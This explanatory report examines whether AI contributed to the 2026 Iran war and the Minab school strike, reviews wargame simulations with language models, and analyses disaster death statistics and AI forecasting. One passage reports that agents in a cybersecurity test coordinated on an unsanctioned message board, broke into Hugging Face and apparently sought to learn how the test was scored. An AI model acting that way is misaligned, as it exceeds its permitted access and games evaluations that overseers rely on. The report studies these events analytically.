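### Did AI help start the Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help find and rank targets. After a month the number of targets had reached 13,000.

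Almost everything officials have said about AI concerns how they fought the war. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration stated in June, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, that it had used his AI model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran.

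None of this shows that AI was necessary for the war to start. President Trump gave the order, and the same countries had already fought in June 2025. AI could have caused the decision only if an AI output, or a belief about AI, influenced the people who made it. No official has publicly described such an output.

A belief about AI is a more plausible cause. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war proved otherwise. If Trump or his advisers chose war because they expected AI to make it short, then AI contributed to its start even if no system recommended it. A pre-war briefing that used Maven's speed to promise a quick victory would be strong evidence of this. But Feldstein was speaking almost nine months into a war that had gone badly, and his remark is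 not evidence of what anyone believed in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise in January of an "AI-first" strategy is only weak evidence.

On the public evidence, a coder using the necessary-cause test should not record the Iran war as caused by AI, but one using the "contributed" test and counting AI's part in the fighting would have to. Coders who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether the world had missed its target.

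### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Even the death toll is still unsettled. O'Connor gives a figure of 156 civilians, including 120 children. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) to Hegseth and Cooper gives a reported total of at least 175. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

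The strike is the best-known recent test of whether outsiders can establish what AI did in a military decision, and so far they mostly cannot. It would not count toward a target for wars caused by AI, because it did not start the war.

The leading explanation for the strike on the school is outdated intelligence. According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used, and The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) describes the school as a former military base. In March, people familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. A week later, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that former military officials and others with knowledge of the campaign blamed humans, not AI.

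Later reports described missed chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence because of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

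If these accounts are right, AI was not sufficient for the strike and may not have been necessary. American forces have made similar mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed human error. The risk of such a disaster without AI, P₀, is therefore well above zero.

But AI may have contributed by speeding up the targeting. Feldstein says military operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. Without Maven, the campaign might have struck fewer targets on the first day, and someone might have looked at this one again. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it copies what militaries already do. Press accounts based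 on US officials also list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

The same facts also support the opposite policy of more automation. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want this because a program that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged the school for a human to check. Whether AI raised or lowered the risk at Minab depends partly on whether the actual campaign is compared with a slower one without AI or an equally fast one with better software.

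The companies have said little that could settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). A researcher coding the event from news reports would not know either. Lawfare argues that it is a mistake to focus on whether AI was part of the targeting process.

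The Pentagon may know much more. The Public's Radio reported that the Pentagon's formal investigation was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Process tracing requires this kind of access. KEYT reports that the findings went to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

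AP (2026), which reconstructed the strike, reported that by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. The Senate Armed Services Committee then backed a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the findings, Amnesty International USA reported. They were still unpublished on 26 November.

A newer study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), analysed many strikes instead of one. It found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven's AI arrived there in December 2017, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This comparison of P₁ with P₀ has the weakness described above. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm by itself. The number of strikes that used Maven also remains classified, so nobody outside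 the military can compare strikes with and without it.

Shabibi's article describes an unusually clear case. During the 2019 raid in Syria that targeted the leader of Islamic State, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If Maven did detect a vehicle that people had missed, AI was necessary for the strike, even though a human ordered it. Maven's reported role became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

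### What open records make possible

Investigations can go much faster when outsiders can study the records, as an incident outside the military shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

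METR found from the agents' records that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. An investigator could use records like these to check each step from the instructions to the break-in. For Minab, the public cannot even tell whether an AI system put the school on the target list.

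Such records have limits. A model's written reasoning may not match what drove its behaviour, which is presumably one reason METR hedged about motive. The AI agents in the Hugging Face case also carried out the attack themselves, whereas the most important steps in a war would probably happen in conversations between people. An AI system's log might show what the system recommended, but not why a president agreed.

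### Crises in simulation

Researchers can't rerun the Iran war without AI, but they can simulate imaginary crises as often as they like and keep every record. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. In each simulation, one language model controlled all eight imaginary countries for 14 one-day turns. Each country had 27 options, from messages and trade deals to nuclear strikes, and could take up to three actions a turn besides sending messages. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

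All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The program sometimes simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

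Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer, at 0, 7 and 14 per cent respectively. Each model led a country only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

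Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal, which is relevant to wars that AI speeds up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A deadline in a game also differs from an AI tool that shortens the time leaders take to decide.

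Payne's study also shows that "caused by" can remain ambiguous even with complete records. In both games in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme nuclear option, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war. Payne explains this in his main text, but some of his footnotes still describe the model as choosing all-out war. On the necessary-cause test, the accident rule caused the final step in both games, but GPT-5.2's decision to escalate so far at least contributed.

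The main objection to these studies is that the models, unlike governments, were not restrained by generals, allies or frightened voters, and their decisions could not kill anyone. The games were also built around crises, so they cannot show how often real crises occur. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably affected the results, and that the results should not be taken as strong evidence of how such systems would behave in general.

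The lack of a comparison is an even bigger problem for establishing causation. Payne's games had no human players, so they provide something like P₁ without P₀. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study is closer to what is needed, but it compares models with people. A government would be more likely to use a model as an adviser, so it would be more useful to compare leaders who have a model's advice with leaders who don't.

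Rivera and colleagues point out, however, that busy leaders may come to approve an AI system's advice with little thought, which would effectively put the system in charge. The more a government works this way, the more its decisions resemble these simulations. The simulations make it plausible that language models could raise the risk of war, but they cannot measure by how much.

### How regulators word it

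Lawmakers have already had to decide when AI causes harm, at least for civilian systems. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident also includes harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly", but it covers the development and use of AI systems as well as their malfunction, and the harm need not be serious.

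A case like Minab could depend on the word "use". If a targeting system works as designed but receives a ten-year-old description of a building, it has not malfunctioned. Under the OECD's wording, its use could still have led indirectly to the deaths. The EU's wording is less clear, because "an incident" of an AI system may or may not include normal operation with bad data.

Both definitions come closest to the "contributed" test, and the EU's reporting rule requires even less proof of a link. A supplier of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough and the limit is 10 days.

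Such broad wording makes sense for reporting, because an unnecessary report does little harm and a missed one may allow the same failure to happen again. It would work badly for a target of zero, because a single doubtful case would mean missing the target. A government that wanted to use this wording in a target would need investigators to apply a stricter test to the reported cases.

The OECD has a separate category, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet done so. If the 1983 warning system had been AI, its false alarm would have been an AI hazard. A register of such near misses would give investigators more cases to study than wars alone, but the EU's reporting rule would not cover the military ones, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

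## How are disaster deaths counted, and have they already been halved?

The candidate target of halving disaster deaths doesn't specify a baseline, a deadline or who would count the deaths. The Sendai Framework, a similar UN agreement from 2015, specifies all three but doesn't say how far deaths must fall. If the candidate target used Sendai's baseline, deadline and counting body, the world would already have met it, according to UN figures. The significance of that result depends on which deaths count as disaster deaths and on two catastrophes, in 2008 and 2010.

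### What governments promised

The framework has seven targets, and the first, target A, covers deaths. According to UNDRR's *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs*, a page from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, governments agreed to "substantially reduce global disaster mortality by 2030". They aim for a lower average death rate in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. The main indicator is:

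rate = (deaths + missing people) ÷ population × 100,000

The count includes missing people because rescuers do not always find bodies. It covers disasters of any size, sudden or slow, caused by natural, technological or biological hazards.

The text has no percentage because governments could not agree on one. Delegation sources told The Japan Times (2015) that Japan, the conference host, and some other countries proposed percentage goals, but Western countries including the United States rejected them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015* (2015) says some delegates wanted measurable targets while others preferred qualitative language. Even a rate per head was contentious, because some delegates feared it would put an extra burden on people in developing countries. Nobody defined "substantially", so a government could call almost any fall a success.

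### The official figures

*The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, shows that the disaster death rate fell by nearly 65 per cent, from 2.11 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2015–2024. The average number of deaths a year fell by 53 per cent, from 88,185 to 41,023. A newer snapshot in UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* gives the same rate of 0.75 for 2016–2025, with an average of 37,900 deaths a year. These figures only show progress so far, because the period that decides the target runs until 2030.

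AI can't have contributed much to most of this fall. A UN midterm review from January 2023 already put the rate for 2012–2021 at 0.84, and major forecasting centres began using AI weather models routinely only later. WFUNA (2025), a federation of UN supporters' associations, reprints the review in a study guide.

However, the figure for the 2005–2014 baseline has changed a lot. The midterm review gave a rate of 1.77, a 2024 United Nations report gave 1.62, and the two sets of figures from 2026 give 2.11 and 2.12. Governments supply the data and can add to their records later. The 2024 report compared its 1.62 with a rate of 0.82 for 2014–2023, a fall of just under half, but 0.82 is well under half of 2.11.

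The population covered by the rate has also changed. Dividing the yearly deaths by the rates gives about 4.2 billion people for the first decade and 5.5 billion for the second, an increase of 31 per cent. The world's population grew by only about 12 per cent between the two decades, so the rest of the increase presumably comes from countries that reported only for the later years. If few people die in disasters in those countries, adding them lowers the rate even if deaths haven't fallen anywhere. But adding countries can only raise the number of deaths, and that number still fell by 53 per cent, so the deaths governments have reported do appear to have more than halved.

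Disaster deaths would not appear to have been halved if the UN included COVID-19. Target A covers biological hazards, but the progress figures leave the pandemic out, a reasonable choice for anyone interested in storms and earthquakes. Governments reported roughly seven million COVID deaths, which would add about 700,000 a year to the later decade, some 17 times the toll from all other disasters.

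### Government reports and EM-DAT

The main independent check is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) runs at the University of Louvain in Belgium. CRED compiles it from data supplied by UN agencies, governments, charities, research institutes and the press. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event normally qualifies if at least ten people die or go missing, at least 100 people are affected, or there is an emergency declaration or a call for international help.

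These thresholds exclude some disasters. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of a village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine. If the villagers manage with help from nearby and cannot declare an emergency, the database does not include the event. The UN's monitor has no such threshold, but UNDRR describes its data as "country-owned" and "government validated". The governments being assessed therefore do the counting, and some may have reasons to undercount.

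EM-DAT's gaps are largest where records are weakest. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* warns of poor coverage in sub-Saharan Africa and advises against using data from before 2000 to study trends. EM-DAT recorded 275 heatwaves between 2000 and 2024, about a third of them in seven countries, including Japan, India, Pakistan and the United States. Most drought deaths are missing because people die slowly from hunger and disease, and the drought isn't recorded as the cause. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the annual report for 2025, cites an estimate of 71,100 extra deaths during 30 months of drought and famine in Somalia, more than four times the 16,607 deaths it lists for all disasters worldwide in 2025.

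### Deaths after the storm

Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, is a well-known example of how much a death toll can depend on how deaths are counted. Officials first reported 16 deaths and later 64, counting only those that someone had linked to the storm. Many other people died over the following months because a power cut stopped their medical equipment or they could not reach a doctor, but their death certificates usually named only the illness.

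Researchers can include such deaths by estimating excess mortality, the difference between how many people died and how many would have died without the disaster:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The expected number usually comes from the same months in earlier years. If a region normally has 2,400 deaths in October but has 2,900 in the October after a hurricane, the excess is 500, which can be calculated without deciding which deaths the storm caused.

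Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard used death records to conclude that Maria had probably killed more than 1,000 people. Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Their sample contained few deaths, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498. Nobody could answer the survey for people who had lived alone and died, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740. The Puerto Rican government commissioned a study from a team at George Washington University, which estimated 2,975 deaths by February 2018. The government adopted that figure, which was 46 times its previous toll.

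Expected deaths are a counterfactual, so researchers can disagree about them. For example, many people left Puerto Rico after the hurricane, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. A researcher who ignores their departure will overestimate expected deaths and underestimate excess deaths.

How deaths are counted matters more over longer periods. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (2024), Rachel Young and Solomon Hsiang studied 501 storms that hit the mainland between 1930 and 2015. They compared monthly deaths in the affected states with the number their statistical model predicted without the storm, and found that deaths stayed higher than predicted for about 15 years. They estimate that an average storm causes 7,000 to 11,000 deaths, compared with 24 in government statistics.

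Storms could plausibly have such long effects, for instance by using up savings that families would have spent on health care. But nobody can trace an individual death to a hurricane 12 years earlier, and a small error in a state's expected death rate, repeated for 15 years, adds up to thousands of deaths. The estimate is therefore much less certain than the estimates for Maria. If it is roughly right, a storm in 2029 will still be causing deaths in 2044, long after the Sendai deadline.

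For a halving target, counting deaths the same way in both periods matters more than counting all of them. If officials miss 45 of every 46 deaths in both decades, both totals are far too low but the ratio between them is correct. The ratio becomes misleading if the counting method changes between the baseline and the later period, as it has for heat deaths.

### Heat in Europe

Hot weather mostly kills people who already have heart, lung or kidney disease, so researchers have to estimate its toll statistically. Joan Ballester and colleagues (2023) used weekly deaths and temperatures from 35 European countries to work out how the risk of dying rises with heat, and attributed about 61,700 deaths to heat in the summer of 2022. Later studies from the same institute in Barcelona put the toll at about 47,700 for 2023 and 62,800 for 2024. These figures include deaths on ordinary hot days, so some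 of the deaths didn't happen during what people would call a disaster.

EM-DAT now includes heat deaths on this scale, but its initial counts were much lower. CRED's *Disasters Year in Review 2022* (2023) gave 30,704 deaths from all disasters in 2022, including a little over 16,000 from heat in Europe. EM-DAT's count of heat deaths for that year has since risen to almost 61,800, according to AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* (2026). For 2024, CRED's *Disaster Year In Review 2024* (2025) listed 16,753 deaths from all hazards, and the database now has 66,825 from heat alone.

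Damien Delforge, a researcher at CRED, told AFP that recent figures are much higher than earlier ones because data on heat deaths, especially from Europe, became easier to get after the pandemic. These data still arrive about a year late, so the 2025 total of 16,607 deaths is provisional. Adding an early estimate, cited by EM-DAT, of 16,469 preventable heat deaths in European cities could roughly double it.

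The database now counts heat deaths in the later decade that it mostly missed in the baseline, with the large exception of the 2010 Russian heatwave. Inconsistent counting also affects comparisons between countries. EM-DAT's *General Issues* explains that when a heatwave crosses a border, the two countries' death tolls may not be comparable because each country's institutions use their own method.

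If heat deaths were fully counted, they would far outnumber deaths from other disasters. The Lancet Countdown, a group that monitors climate and health, estimates that heat killed 546,000 people a year worldwide in 2012–2021, up 63 per cent from the 1990s, according to AFP. With those deaths included, total disaster deaths would be rising, and halving them would depend mainly on reducing heat deaths.

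### The baseline calculation

A list of EM-DAT's yearly totals in UNISDR's *2018* (2019), published under UNDRR's former name, makes it possible to test the halving directly. These are the ten baseline years:

| Year | Deaths | Year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 88,673 | 2010 | 297,140 |
| 2006 | 24,239 | 2011 | 51,434 |
| 2007 | 16,960 | 2012 | 10,319 |
| 2008 | 235,256 | 2013 | 21,859 |
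| 2009 | 10,672 | 2014 | 7,993 |

The decade's deaths add up to 764,545, an average of 76,455 a year. Cyclone Nargis killed 138,366 people in Myanmar in 2008, by CRED's count, and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed 222,570, according to the *Annual Disaster Statistical Review 2010*. These two disasters caused 47 per cent of the decade's deaths. Without them, the average is 40,361 a year.

EM-DAT's latest report gives an average of 57,429 deaths a year over 2005–2024, or about 1,148,600 in total. Subtracting deaths in the baseline decade, 2005–2014, leaves about 384,000 for 2015–2024, or 38,400 a year. The 2015–2024 estimate is approximate because CRED may have revised its figures for some baseline years since 2019.

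| Deaths a year, 2015–2024 | Against the full baseline (76,455) | Against the baseline without Nargis and Haiti (40,361) |
|---|---|---|
| 38,400 (all deaths now in EM-DAT) | Down 49.8%: just misses | Down 5%: misses |
| 20,700 (without heat deaths from 2022 to 2024) | Down 73%: passes | Down 49%: just misses |

The fall in deaths between the two decades can therefore be anywhere from 5 to 73 per cent. In the top left cell, the later decade misses the target by fewer than 200 deaths a year, so a routine revision of the figures could mean that the target was met.

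A fair comparison also excludes the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria from the later decade. That earthquake caused about two-thirds of the 86,473 deaths that EM-DAT (2024) initially counted for that year. Without it, the later average is about 32,600, which is 19 per cent below the baseline without Nargis and Haiti and well short of a halving.

The toll of a single disaster can decide whether deaths have been halved. Haiti's government put the earthquake's toll at 316,000, while a survey by Kolbe and colleagues (2010) suggested about 159,000. Deaths fell by 55 per cent if the full baseline uses the government's figure, but by only 45 per cent if it uses the survey's. The starting year also matters, because a baseline of 2004–2013 would include the Indian Ocean tsunami, raising the average to almost 100,000 and turning the near miss into a fall of 62 per cent.

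### Why ten years are too few

As with war deaths, a few enormous disasters can kill more people than all the others combined. A ten-year average therefore depends mostly on whether one of them fell within those ten years.

The standard error roughly measures the uncertainty of such an average. It is the standard deviation of the yearly totals, about 104,000, divided by the square root of the number of years. For the baseline decade it is about 33,000. The usual range, two standard errors either side of the average, is about 11,000 to 142,000 deaths a year. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula works badly for data with rare extremes and ten years may not include any of the deadliest disasters that could happen.

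A single disaster could also change the UN's figures substantially. One more earthquake as deadly as Haiti's would add about 22,000 deaths a year to a ten-year average. This would raise the later average from 41,023 to about 63,300 and shrink the fall since 2005–2014 from 53 per cent to 28 per cent, even if every country's warnings and buildings were as good as before.

This helps explain how experts can disagree about similar numbers. Marina Romanello, who directs the Lancet Countdown, told AFP that deaths from weather disasters have fallen because people have become much better at coping. Tobias Grimm, chief climate scientist at the reinsurer Munich Re, sees "no clear trend" in deaths from natural disasters. In his company's data, which exclude heat and drought, deaths averaged 17,800 a year over the past ten years and 41,900 over the past thirty. Romanello's explanation is more convincing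 for storms and floods, where forecasts give people time to leave, than for earthquakes.

### Steadier measures

One alternative is the median, the middle value when the years are ranked by deaths. EM-DAT's report for 2023 gives a median of 19,290 deaths a year over the previous 20 years, compared with an average of 64,148. Using CRED's first counts for the years since 2019, the median fell by 42 per cent, from about 23,000 in 2005–2014 to about 13,400 in 2015–2024. Adding the heat deaths counted later does not change the median, because 2022, 2023 and 2024 were already in the deadlier half of the decade.

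But the median is stable because it doesn't depend on how many people the deadliest disasters kill. The Haiti earthquake could have killed ten times as many people without changing it. A government could also meet a target for the median by preventing ordinary floods while leaving a city full of buildings that will collapse in the next big earthquake.

Another option is to count each type of hazard separately, which would at least prevent an earthquake from hiding a fall in flood deaths. *How many people died in disasters in 2024?*, by Hannah Ritchie of the newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, shows that earthquakes dominate nearly all of the deadliest years. It leaves out deaths from extreme temperatures because the records are so uneven.

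Counting each type of disaster separately does not remove the problem of rare events, though. In AFP's analysis of EM-DAT data, storm deaths fell by 80 per cent, from 184,237 in the decade before 2015 to 36,652 in 2015–2025, but Cyclone Nargis alone accounts for three-quarters of the earlier total. Without Nargis, storm deaths fell by about 20 per cent, and the annual average fell slightly more because the later period is a year longer. Flood deaths, which included no comparable catastrophe, fell by 16 per cent. Splitting the total also leaves fewer events in each category and gives officials more numbers to choose from, so they can pick the most flattering.

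The most thorough solution is to use a model to estimate expected deaths, as insurers do for losses. The model contains thousands of possible earthquakes, storms and floods, and for each one it multiplies the yearly chance of the event by the number of people it would kill. The sum is the expected number of deaths a year. Suppose a cyclone with a 1-in-50 chance each year would kill 100,000 people. It adds 2,000 expected deaths a year whether or not it strikes. If new shelters would halve its toll, that figure falls to 1,000 as soon as they open.

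Using a model's expected death toll would remove most of the luck from the target, but officials would no longer be counting deaths. The model's fatality rates have to come from incomplete records of past disasters, and a change in its assumptions could halve the expected toll without protecting anyone. To check the model against deaths from the rarest disasters, researchers would have to wait for the same kind of catastrophes that make the ten-year average so unstable.

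## How much of a fall in disaster deaths could be credited to AI?

Even an accurate count of disaster deaths doesn't show why the number changed. AI could reduce deaths in several ways, for example by helping engineers find weak buildings, but its most obvious contribution is to forecasting. A forecast saves lives only if someone turns it into a warning, the warning reaches the people in danger, they act on it, and what they do protects them.

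### The arithmetic of a warning

Some assumed numbers show how much gets lost along the way. Suppose disasters kill 40,000 people a year, which is close to the recent average, and 30 per cent of them die in hazards that forecasts can help with, such as storms, floods and heatwaves. AI raises the share of people who get a warning and act on it by 10 percentage points, and acting halves a person's risk of dying. The saving is:

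40,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 600 lives a year

This is 1.5 per cent of all disaster deaths, against a target of 50 per cent.

The estimate is slightly too low if some people already act on warnings. If 40 per cent do, the 12,000 deaths from forecastable hazards would have been 15,000 without warnings. Raising the share who act to 50 per cent would cut these deaths to 11,250, saving 750 lives, or 1.9 per cent of all disaster deaths.

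Even perfect forecasts would not be enough to meet the target under these assumptions. Preventing every death from storms, floods and heat would cut the total by 30 per cent, and earthquakes would cause most of the remaining deaths. The answer would be different if officials fully counted heat deaths, because forecastable hazards would then make up most of the total.

Ten percentage points is also a lot to expect from better forecasts alone. The table below again uses assumed numbers. Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the last column is the product of the other four.

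| | Forecast comes in time | Officials issue a warning | People receive it | People act | Share who get a warning and act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 19.6% |
| Better forecasts | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 25.2% |
| Better delivery | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 25.2% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 32.4% |

Improving forecasting from 70 to 90 per cent adds only 5.6 percentage points at the end of the chain. Using loudspeakers and volunteers to improve delivery by the same amount adds just as much, without any AI.

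Both improvements together add 12.8 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, because a good forecast helps more when people hear about it. This makes the credit hard to divide. Removing either the better forecasts or the better delivery from the combination would lose 7.2 points, so crediting each with the loss from its removal would give a total of 14.4 points, more than the whole improvement.

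### How good the forecasts are

Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. AI models may therefore forecast disasters poorly, because the most dangerous weather may be unlike anything in their training data.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares AI models with the main European physics model over land areas worldwide. The AI models forecast extreme heat better, including record heat, and missed far fewer record-breaking events. Both kinds of model produce many possible forecasts for the same day, which researchers can use to estimate the chance of an event. The AI models' probabilities were reliable for extremes, meaning that events given a 20 per cent chance, for example, happened about 20 per cent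 of the time.

The study covers only one year of operational forecasts and one variable. The researchers warn that conclusions about individual models depend on the data used to check them. They leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond anything in the historical record.

The evidence for AI forecasting is good for heat, where death counts are least consistent, but much weaker for rare, severe storms. This gap matters for a target on disaster deaths because a single cyclone like Nargis can account for most of a decade's storm deaths and determine whether the world meets the target.

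### Who gets the warning

The UN's Early Warnings for All initiative aims to protect everyone on Earth with early warning systems by the end of 2027. Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), a reprinted UN News story, says that some 136 countries, or 70 per cent, now report having a system that covers several kinds of hazard. That is 17 more than in March 2025.

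This figure counts countries that report having a system, not people who receive warnings. In Gallup's 2023 World Risk Poll, about 30 per cent of people worldwide said they had experienced a disaster linked to a natural hazard in the previous five years, and three in ten of those said they had received no warning.

Better forecasts do little for people who don't receive warnings. In the Indian state of Bihar, Google uses machine learning to forecast river floods and sends alerts to Android phones. But only about one in five respondents used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in the state, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Most households hear about floods from other people.

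Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a randomised trial, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, to test whether volunteers could close this gap. It includes 319 panchayats, local governing bodies that each cover two to five villages. In all of them, Android users with location services switched on get Google's alerts. In 160 chosen at random, trained volunteers also pass on the alerts by loudspeaker, phone, text message and home visits.

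The first results cover June to October 2022. Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* reports that people in places with volunteers were 27 per cent more likely to receive any alert and 50 per cent more likely to receive one before the water arrived. They received 2.37 more alerts on average, an increase of 290 per cent, which implies a rise from about 0.8 alerts to 3.2.

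These results measure whether people received warnings, not whether they survived. The planned survey of 5,000 households also asks about protective behaviour, income, health and deaths, but Jagnani and Pande left open the question of the effect on lives. Because both groups get forecasts from the same AI system, the trial can show the volunteers' effect but not the AI's.

### Behaviour, income and deaths

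India's monsoon programme reached far more people, but it was meant to help farmers decide when to plant. In 2025 the government sent AI forecasts of when the rains would start to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) calls this the largest targeted use of AI weather forecasts for farmers anywhere. Precision Development, a nonprofit, designed the messages and tested them with farmers.

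*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers tested the programme's models on years that were not in their training data, using a definition of the monsoon's start that matters for crops. The models had useful skill weeks in advance. In 2025 the forecasts also captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance across the country.

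This is good evidence that AI forecasts can be accurate and reach huge numbers of people. Evidence on what farmers do with forecasts comes from earlier studies. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes one in which farmers who learned that the growing season would be shorter than they expected planted less land. Another found that accurate forecasts helped farmers raise yields and cut costs. Higher incomes may eventually save lives, but neither finding is about deaths.

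In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) combined twelve years of US death records and weather forecasts to see whether more people died of heat or cold when the forecast was wrong. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, but forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them.

More accurate forecasts save lives because underestimating heat causes more deaths than overestimating it prevents. Suppose the temperature reaches 38°C on two days, after forecasts of 35°C for the first and 41°C for the second. If the first error causes four deaths and the second prevents none, the two errors cause four deaths in total. If the second error prevented four deaths by making people more careful, better forecasts would not change the total. In mathematical terms, accuracy reduces deaths only if the risk of death is a convex function of the forecast error.

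Shrader and colleagues estimate that making US forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. Their 2022 draft of *Fatal Errors* gave 1,700, so the estimate depends noticeably on details of the analysis. It also does not directly measure AI's effect, because the forecasts they studied came before weather services began using AI models routinely. Applying the estimate to AI would require knowing how much AI improves the accuracy of the forecasts that Americans see.

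Many of those 2,200 people would probably die on days that nobody would call a disaster. AI forecasts could therefore save many lives without changing the disaster statistics much.

### Do good warning systems cut deaths sixfold?

The UN often supports the case for warning systems by comparing countries. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) reports that disaster mortality is "nearly six times lower" in countries with more comprehensive systems than in countries with limited ones. According to Global Issues, the 2026 edition puts the ratio at 6.1 and finds 3.2 times fewer people affected. The United Nations' *EarlyWarnings FastFacts* (December 2025) still gave the mortality ratio as eight.

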